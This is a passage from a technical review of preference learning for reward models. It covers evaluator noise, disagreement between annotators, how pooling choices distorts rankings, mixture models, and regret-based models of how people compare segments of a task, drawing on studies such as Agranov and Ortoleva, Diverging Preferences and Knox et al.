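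But this measure of inconsistency uses a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated answers to the same prompt. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected from a random selection of prompts. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm as severe will get a lower value than someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones, even if neither ever changes their mind. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts on the same theme.

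### Learning and fatigue

Independent draws at a fixed rate also require that practice and tiredness have no effect. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that most models of human feedback are static, whereas people's knowledge, energy and motivation change during a session. Their paper proposes research questions but contains no measurements, and there is still little direct evidence of how much fatigue affects preference labels.

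Overall self-agreement is a weak test for fatigue. Suppose an evaluator's β falls from 2 to 0.5 during a session, so that on pairs with a gap of 1 they are right 88% of the time at the start and 62% at the end. If they judge each pair once at the start and once at the end, their self-agreement will be 59%. Constant accuracy with the same average would give 63%, and detecting such a small difference would take a lot of data. Repeating pairs within each part of the session would be much more informative, since self-agreement would be 79% at the start and 53% at the end.

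If answers are independent draws at a fixed rate, they should change equally often in both directions, because right-then-wrong and wrong-then-right both have probability p(1 − p). But an evaluator who learns to check facts will switch from inaccurate responses to accurate ones more often than the reverse. If 70 out of 100 changed answers went towards the more accurate response, noise at a fixed rate would be a very unlikely explanation.

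In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the same annotators labelled the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after a larger annotation project, which could show whether they learned from the work. Low self-agreement can be a good sign if the later labels are better. Averaging the two rounds, or fitting a single β to both, would treat that improvement as noise.

### Varying on purpose

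People sometimes change their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries, with one randomly selected round determining their pay. In the first part, each question appeared three times, without warning and with other questions in between. In a later part, students were told in advance that they would see the same question three times in a row.

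When the repeats were spaced out, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats were immediate and announced, 71% did. On each hard question, where neither lottery was clearly better, between 33% and 48% of students varied their answers to the immediate repeats. Hardly anyone varied their answers to the other questions.

The difference in average payout did not explain which questions were hard. In one easy question, one lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the other always paid 17. The first paid 2.5 cents more on average, but just 6% of students varied their answers to the spaced repeats. In a hard question where the averages differed by 36 cents, 39% did. This is further evidence against the claim that equal gaps are equally hard.

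Several findings suggest that much of the variation was deliberate. When a hard question came up three times in a row, students took a median of seven seconds to answer the first time and two seconds each time after that. The repeat answers were as fast as answers to questions where one lottery was obviously better, so students were probably not thinking the question through again. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had varied their answers. Of these students, 41 said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge their bets, and none called it a mistake. Of all students, 29% paid a small fee at least once to have a computer flip a coin for them, which makes little sense for someone who prefers one lottery at that moment.

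The effect also appeared with larger gambles and other kinds of choices. In short follow-up experiments with immediate repeats, half of 26 students varied their answers when the stakes were ten times as high, as did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments now and later and 42% of 57 choosing how to divide money among people.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a model with a fresh random disturbance for every answer, even to consecutive identical questions, could also produce these results. The single-temperature model is one such model, so it can match how often people choose each lottery. But it would treat deliberate variation as error, and it might mispredict how often people repeat their answers. Someone who flips a coin for each answer gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, whereas someone who wants to hedge will choose each option at least once.

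It is unclear how far this applies to preference labelling. Hedging made sense for the students because only one of their choices would count. Evaluators usually earn the same whichever response they pick, and they rarely know that a question will be repeated. But *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys evidence that people who like to randomise in one domain tend to do so in others. An evaluator who sees merit in both responses might therefore pick each some of the time. An easy way to test this would be to tell evaluators that some comparisons will be repeated, then repeat them immediately.

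### No opinion and opinions formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues took the idea of a non-attitude from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some policy questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers to the same questions. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

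The temperature formula was designed for a third situation, where someone has a stable opinion but sometimes fails to express it. It can represent someone with no opinion only if that person's answers get their own β of 0, which keeps those answers from affecting the fitted rewards. Under a shared β, random answers count as evidence that two responses are about equally good. If 20 evaluators prefer A and 80 have no opinion and flip a coin, A wins about 60% of the time. With β = 1, the fitted reward gap is only 0.41, even though everyone with an opinion preferred A. People without opinions may also answer by a rule, such as always picking the longer response, and then they will agree with themselves every time.

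Opinions formed on the spot are harder to represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to treat someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. The difficulty comes when the answer depends on something the system should not learn, such as the wording of the question. Suppose an evaluator picks A 90% of the time when the question mentions helpfulness and 20% of the time when it mentions safety. If half the questions use each wording, A wins 55% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.2, which doesn't match the evaluator's behaviour under either wording. Giving each wording its own positive β would not help, because a positive β cannot change which response is preferred.

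Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models, such as ones with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all of this. They accept that such models exist but reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different responses. They say developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions when people are forming opinions on the spot, fix the task or screen annotators when the measurement is at fault, and train on genuine preferences. They add that the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings is the kind of pattern standard noise models handle worst.

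The argument about different responses is stronger because the harm correlation does not come from repeated questions, but a richer model can still handle some of these cases. If the developer can identify a non-attitude, setting β to 0 for it has the same effect as discarding it. A model with a term for the wording could also fit the evaluator who switches between A and B, but the developer would still have to decide which wording's answers the system should learn from.

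## Disagreement between people

Evaluators who each answer consistently can still disagree with one another. The fourth of the six claims is that one reward function and one β apply to everyone. If that were true, two people would agree on a pair as often as one person who judged it twice would agree with themselves.

### How often evaluators agree

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group agreed about 77% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Taken alone, these rates are consistent with the single-temperature model. For example, two people who each independently pick the better response 84% of the time will agree on 73% of pairs.

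Agreement rates also depend heavily on how researchers count ties. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) collected human votes on chatbot answers, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties counted as a third possible answer, and 81% of the time with ties excluded. Random guessing would give 33% and 50% agreement, respectively. Many papers instead report a kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With two equally common answers, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

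*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found a kappa of only 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts who compared pairs of chatbot answers and could call a tie. Wu and Aji planted faults in many of the answers, so we can compare the two groups fault by fault. The table shows, in Elo points (the chess rating scale), how far each group rated a correct answer of about 100 words above a version with one kind of fault.

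| Fault | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |

Elo differences are proportional to log-odds, so if the two groups shared one reward function and differed only in β, the experts' figure would be the same multiple of the crowdworkers' figure in every row. Instead, the experts' figure is about four times as large for major factual errors and half as large for spelling. The experts judged only 200 comparisons spread over 12 kinds of answer, so the differences in the lower rows could easily be due to chance, but the one in the first row probably isn't. Wu and Aji found that the experts were more diligent about checking facts.

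### Separating noise from real differences

Let p be the probability that a particular evaluator picks response A over response B. If repeated answers are independent, then

self-agreement − inter-evaluator agreement = 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across evaluators. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove an equivalent result for rates of disagreement. The difference is zero if everyone has the same p, however noisy they are, and grows as people settle on different answers. Here are three hypothetical groups:

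| Group | Self-agreement | Inter-evaluator agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 0 points |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 100% | 58% | 42 points |
| Everyone prefers A; half pick it 88% of the time, half 62% | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

The people in the third group differ only in β, and the effect is small. If everyone usually picks the same response, every p lies between 50% and 100%, so the difference between the two agreement rates cannot exceed 12.5 points. A larger difference means that some people usually pick A while others usually pick B, which no set of positive β values can produce from one reward function.

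The calculation requires rates of self-agreement and agreement between people that come from the same people judging the same pairs, so subtracting published figures from different studies does not work. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choice 68% of the time, while InstructGPT's evaluators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the same people had judged the same pairs, self-agreement could be lower only by chance. A developer could measure the difference to within about six points with 500 repeated pairs and another 500 answers from second evaluators.

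If people disagree with each other much more often than they change their own answers when asked again, then some of the disagreement persists. This doesn't show that the disagreement comes from values, since some people may make the same mistake both times. People who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are, which makes the difference between the two rates too large.

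Saravanan and colleagues also consider people with no opinion. If each person answers once and 70% choose A, up to 60% of evaluators might have no preference while the other 40% firmly prefer A, or everyone might have a preference. Giving people the option to abstain distinguishes these cases, but repeating the question does not, because a person with no preference answers just like one who wavers. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data, and their proofs assume that people without a preference choose each option with equal probability.

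### Pairs that divide annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets for which they had each annotator's answers. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and could call a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference between the scores.

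A pair counted as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from that release would be too high.

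The share of divided pairs does not by itself show that people have different tastes. If four people each independently picked the better response 88% of the time, they would split on 40% of pairs. The strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as noise, because random error should rarely make the worse response look significantly better.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they could assign several causes to one pair.

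| Possible cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
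| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the responses and did not have repeated answers from the same annotators. If two responses differ in length, one person may always prefer the short one and another the long one, or everyone may find the trade-off between brevity and detail difficult and answer inconsistently. The researchers would record "length" as the cause in both cases. They also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

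The results for reward models are clearer. A model that represents annotators well should give divided pairs a small reward gap. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2 scores from labels combined across annotators, and measured the average difference between its scores for the two responses:

| Type of pair | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
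| Most annotators called a tie | 0.86 |
| Annotators were divided | 1.22 |
| Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 |

The model was thus more decisive about divided pairs than about ties. Its average gap was larger still when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, though not as large as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's answer instead of a combined label did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap could identify divided pairs, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. The standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Language models used as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, one judge chose a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed.

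The logistic formula is probably not the only reason a network gives one response a clear lead when people are divided. With many answers to one pair, the formula would fit an even split with a score gap near zero. But a network is trained on only a few answers per pair, so it has to generalise from features that preferred responses usually have. If people prefer longer responses on average, the network may give the longer response a clear lead even in a pair where the difference in length divides them.

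### Disagreement with a committee of reward models

Most preference datasets contain one answer per pair, so they can't directly show how often people agree. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead counted how many of eight reward models agreed with each human label in Anthropic's public dataset. All eight models had scored well on the RewardBench test.

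| Models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On over 25% of pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human label. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators look at 40 pairs from each group. The annotators explained their answers and could call both responses good or both bad. When no model agreed with the original label, the annotators usually sided with the models. Yeh and colleagues examined the cases where most annotators opposed the original label and judged 64% of those labels to be clear mistakes. In one case, a user who liked board games asked for other date ideas, and the chosen response suggested board games again.

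Clear mistakes in that group therefore make up less than 5% of the whole dataset. They look like the lapses discussed earlier, though some may be misreadings that the same person would repeat.

When the three annotators disagreed with each other, however, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the unreliability to mistakes. They attributed 37% to different thresholds, such as when annotators noticed the same fault but disagreed about how serious it was. Another 29% came from different criteria, such as whether a follow-up question is more helpful than a direct answer, and 28% from subjective requests such as travel recommendations. This is somewhat better evidence of real differences than the MultiPref analysis because the annotators explained their reasoning, but they did not judge the pairs twice either.

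The annotators called both responses bad in many harmlessness pairs. Someone who has to choose between two harmful responses may pick almost at random, which would explain much of the disagreement between models and labels on those pairs.

A committee of models is a weak measure of human error. The eight models also learned from preference data, so they may share biases and could all prefer a longer response that is no better. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match people's true preferences. When most of the models disagree with a label, the evaluator may have made a mistake or may belong to a minority with different tastes.

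Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data by reversing labels that contradicted every model's prediction and removing harmlessness pairs with one to three votes. GPT-4o judged a chatbot trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because reversing or removing labels that are hard for reward models to predict makes a test easier.

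### What happens when answers are pooled

Suppose β = 1 for everyone, 70% of people favour A by 1 unit of reward, and 30% favour B by 4. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it 2% of the time, so A wins about 52% of comparisons (0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 2%). A single reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A a reward 0.07 higher than B's. Yet averaged over everyone, the reward for B is 0.5 higher, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

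With these two groups, self-agreement would be 71% and inter-evaluator agreement 50%. The 21-point difference is well above the 12.5-point limit for people who rank the responses the same way, so a developer with repeated answers from the same people could detect the problem. The pooled choice rate of 52% would look like a near-even choice between two similar responses.

The response that wins also depends on β, even though nobody's values change:

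| β for everyone | A's share of choices | Response ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | B |
| 1 | 52% | A |
| 2 | 62% | A |
| Very high | 70% | A |

Noisy people choose noticeably more consistently when their preference is stronger, so the minority's strong preference counts for more. If people are reliable, both groups nearly always pick their favourite however strong their preference, and pooling their choices amounts to a majority vote. More careful evaluators would therefore make the learned ranking worse in this example, if the goal is average reward.

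However, choices alone cannot establish that B has the higher average reward because, as with a single evaluator, they do not separate β from the scale of the reward. If the minority favoured B by only 1 unit and had a β of 4, it would give the same answers, but A would have the higher average reward, by 0.4. Preferring B requires an outside reason to think that the minority cares more, rather than that it judges more consistently.

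Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of pooling. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an evaluator's answer but is not given to the reward model, such as who the evaluator is or which instructions they received. They prove that fitting the standard formula ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and uniformly random pairs.

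Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The information is very valuable to students who need the grant. Mentioning the grant therefore has a high average benefit but a low Borda count, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

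Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context adds independent disturbances with the same distribution to every response, and the disturbances meet a mild condition. This describes people who waver about equally on everything, but not a topic that matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with hidden context.

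The Borda count also depends on which responses happen to be in the dataset. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If responses 1 and 2 appear equally often, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but reverses them when it makes up 4%. This reversal remains even with unlimited comparisons. When all three responses are equally common, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2 at a temperature of 1 and below it at a temperature of 2. Under the single-temperature model, changing response 3's share or the temperature could not alter the order.

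Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in opinion data. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third preference of each group. The answer with the highest average reward was "not at all likely". A modest shift in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed which one had the highest Borda count.

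These examples treat average reward as the correct standard, which is debatable. Shirali and colleagues defend it by proving that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary features of how the rewards are expressed. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) similarly objects that standard pooling gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can pass over a response that would beat every other response head to head, which supporters of majority rule object to.

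### A separate β for each evaluator

If people share one reward function but differ in reliability, the natural repair is to give each evaluator k a separate value, βₖ:

P(A over B) = σ(βₖ(r(A) − r(B))).

Crowdsourcing researchers have used related models for years. In Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, an evaluator reports the answer generated by the Bradley–Terry formula with probability qₖ, and the opposite answer otherwise. A qₖ of 95% is equivalent to a lapse rate of 10%. Under Crowd-BT, an unreliable evaluator therefore makes mistakes even on very easy pairs, whereas under the formula above, even a low positive βₖ leads to almost no errors once the gap is large enough.

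Developers usually know neither the correct answers nor each evaluator's reliability. Expectation-maximization estimates both by alternating between them. It might start from the majority answer on each pair and estimate how often each evaluator matches it. It then recomputes the probable answers, giving more weight to the evaluators who matched most often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This works well when evaluators make independent mistakes about something with a right answer, but when they have different tastes, it labels those in the minority as unreliable.

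An evaluator's reliability may also vary by topic. Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman (2022) studied evaluators who are experts on some comparisons and novices on others, using simulated evaluators whose expertise was set in advance. Peter Barnett and colleagues (2023) assumed that each evaluator's β was known and asked whom a system should consult. They found that asking a less reliable evaluator is often more informative. This result fits the earlier point that errors carry information about the size of the gap, and it depends just as heavily on knowing β.

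An evaluator can have a negative β, meaning that they usually pick the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates a signed β for each evaluator together with the reward, so that consistently wrong answers count as evidence in the opposite direction. But reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot show which evaluators are right.

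Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable evaluators outnumber adversarial ones. They start with all rewards at zero and all β values equal, so that the majority determines the initial direction. With three reliable simulated evaluators and one adversarial one, the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36% when the rewards started from large random values. With one reliable evaluator and three adversarial ones, it failed every time. An evaluator who reversed only some of their answers got a β near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored their answers instead of inverting them.

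Negative values of β are risky when people disagree about what they want. In the pooling example, the majority favours A by 1 unit with β = 1. A model with one reward function can match the minority's choices perfectly by giving the minority a β of −4. The minority's strong preference for B then counts as strong evidence that A is better. A developer would want to rule out real disagreement before inverting anyone's answers, but a good fit to the choices does not rule it out.

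The evidence for these methods comes mostly from simulations in which everyone shares one reward function. Hosseini and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated evaluators, even in the robot tasks. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes MixDPO, which learns how sensitivity to the reward gap is distributed across the population without estimating it for each person. MixDPO still lets people differ only in how strongly they respond to a gap, and the paper cautions against assuming that a fitted scale measures annotation noise.

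### More than one reward function

If people want different things, a more faithful model gives each type of evaluator its own reward function. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with expectation-maximization. Their method alternates between estimating how likely each user is to belong to each type and training a model for each type. Researchers don't need to know in advance whether the types correspond to age, politics or anything else.

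The main obstacle is that comparisons of two responses may not reveal the types. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half the population ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. If each person makes just one comparison, the two populations produce identical data however many people take part.

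Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations, which is why Chidambaram and colleagues argue for "ternary preferences". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states the general result that pairwise preferences do not identify the mixture when evaluators differ, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. InstructGPT's evaluators ranked several responses at a time, but the training procedure broke each ranking into pairs.

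Recording who gave each answer also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that if each answer comes with a second answer from the same user, DPO can approximately correct for differences between users. Improving on this approximation takes more feedback. When every type of user has given feedback on every pair, they found a training objective that leads to the best single model for the whole population, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no objective that trains the model directly, without a reward model, can use the other pairs and still lead to the best single model. A developer who wants to use all the data must train a separate reward model for each type.

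A less ambitious approach is to predict how much people's rewards vary without identifying the types. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's single reward with a distribution, such as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. They tested this on human labels from Anthropic's dataset, where some evaluators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Combining the labels without recording which was which creates hidden context. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combination, so the method detected the mixture.

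They also tested whether reward models preferred harmful responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
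| Distribution, both, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the low end of its predicted reward distribution, which penalises responses that some evaluators would strongly dislike. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since harmful responses scored by their average reward did better than under the standard model. Using the low end is a choice about how to treat disagreement, and it suits safety better than it suits jokes or poems. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so it was probably sharper than disagreement between people following the same instructions.

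Zhang and colleagues used the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test models that predict distributions. The earlier training method of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted individual answers in MultiPref with 53.3% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the best standard model trained on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to allow similar responses to have correlated rewards, much as Thurstone's full law does. Accuracy rose to 66.4%, and the score for identifying divided pairs was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the standard model. On HelpSteer2, the best score for identifying divided pairs was 0.648. It came from a model that predicted how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, but its accuracy was about two points below the standard model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such predictions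 to remove divided pairs from training or handle them separately, but at these scores the models would miss many divided pairs and flag many on which people agree.

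## Evaluators who compare something other than the assumed reward

Separate β values, several reward functions and predicted spreads of reward are different ways to model how answers vary or whose reward they reflect. Each approach still relies on the fifth of the six claims, that evaluators compare the quantity the developer has in mind. If evaluators compare something else, even perfectly consistent choices can look like noise.

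Suppose an evaluator always chooses by one quantity while the developer's formula uses another, and the two quantities order 70% of pairs the same way. By the developer's measure, the evaluator gets the other 30% wrong. If the measured gap is 1 on every pair, the fitted β is 0.85, the same as for someone who wavers and gets 30% wrong. Repeating the questions would distinguish the two, because the first evaluator would never change an answer.

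Evaluators may compare something superficial, such as the length of a response, or something sensible that the developer overlooked. The best evidence comes from people who watch part of a task and judge it by both the reward earned so far and how well the rest is likely to go.

### Partial return and regret

When a task has many steps, evaluators often compare segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. The usual model scores a segment by its partial return R, the sum of the rewards earned during the segment. With β = 1,

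P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)).

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that comparing segments by partial return, the sum of rewards within each segment, ignores where a segment starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has not yet received a penalty, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

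They propose that people judge segments by regret, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If every action has a predictable result,

regret(A) = V(start) − (R(A) + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onwards. The choice formula then becomes

P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

For example, suppose a delivery van is 10 moves from its destination. The last move earns a reward of 50 and each earlier move earns −1, so the most the van can earn is 41. In segment A, it makes three moves towards the destination. In segment B, it makes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin worth 1 on the third.

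| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Most the van can still earn | 44 | 38 |
| Regret | 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0 | 41 − (−2 + 38) = 5 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose A only 27% of the time, while the regret model predicts 99%. If an evaluator follows the regret model, nearly all of their answers on this pair will be errors under the partial-return model. Fitting β to this pair alone would give −5, as if the evaluator were deliberately picking the worse segment.

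When luck affects the result, regret uses expected rewards rather than the rewards received. Under regret, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return favours any winning ticket. The two models agree when luck plays no part and both segments start from the same position and run to the end of the task, because there are no future prospects left to compare.

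### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the game. Every other move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A roadblock added $1 to that cost, and a coin reduced it by $1. Bad driving was easy to recognise, but the best route was hard to work out from most positions.

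Participants learned these rewards from instructions and from practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They then drove the van twice on the experiment's map and judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, usually three moves long, by answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Of 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 who scored poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences, not counting "can't tell" answers.

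In the most direct test, Knox and colleagues held the difference in partial return constant. They looked at one group of pairs in which the first segment's partial return was exactly $1 lower than the second's, and another in which it was $2 lower. Within each group, the partial-return model predicts the same choice rate for every pair. But people chose the first segment more often when its prospects had improved more than the second's, so they were considering something besides partial return. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups, with p below 0.0001.

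Knox and colleagues then compared how well each model predicted answers held back from fitting. They fitted the scale of the reward separately for each model, which is equivalent to fitting β. The table gives the average penalty per answer, using the logarithmic penalty from reward modelling. The last column converts this into a choice rate, assuming that people chose the favoured segment at the same rate on every pair.

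| Model | Average penalty | Equivalent choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Separate weights for start, partial return and end | 0.548 | 76% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but not as well as a model that could weight the three parts of regret separately. The best weights were −0.53 for the value of the starting position, 1 for partial return and 0.94 for the value of the final position. The weights would be −1, 1 and 1 under regret, and 0, 1 and 0 under partial return. People therefore seem to have given almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half the weight that regret assigns to where it began.

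The size of regret's advantage depends on the choice of pairs. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so regret would probably have a smaller advantage on randomly chosen pairs. The participants also knew the reward function and had passed a test on it, which is usually not possible for real evaluators of AI systems.

Using regret also helped to learn a reward from the choices. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large amounts of data, but regret did so more often with small amounts. Partial return led to worse driving than random moves until Knox and colleagues collected extra pairs to help it.

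If evaluators compare segments of equal length by partial return, their choices cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every move. Adding 2 to the reward for each move raises both partial returns by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But a van that loses 1 for each move would then earn 1 instead, and would do best by never arriving. Choices based on regret can reveal the constant because it changes which moves are best.

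### Steering people towards the assumed quantity

A developer could keep the preference model and try to get people to choose the way it assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this with the delivery game. They showed people the partial return or regret of each segment, trained them to choose by one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question.

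The table shows how often people's choices matched the ordering by the target quantity. Each control group judged segments without the intervention.

| Method | Target quantity | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
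| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, choices matched regret more often than partial return. This supports the earlier finding with new participants, including some who played a space game with different rewards.

The display had large effects, although nobody told participants to use the numbers. But some of the effect may come from differences between the groups' pairs. Pairs in which one segment ended early made up about 21% of the control group's data, but 46% of the data from people who saw partial returns and 41% from people who saw regrets. Such pairs may have been easier to judge. The method is only a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the rewards well enough to display them would not need to learn them.

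Training is more practical. Participants learned to calculate the target quantity, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs without feedback. The control group judged the same pairs. Training on partial return carried over to the space game, but training on regret did not. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate in that experiment and rated themselves worse at working out the target quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret in two games was too tiring. The control group's choices also matched regret fairly well already, leaving less room for improvement.

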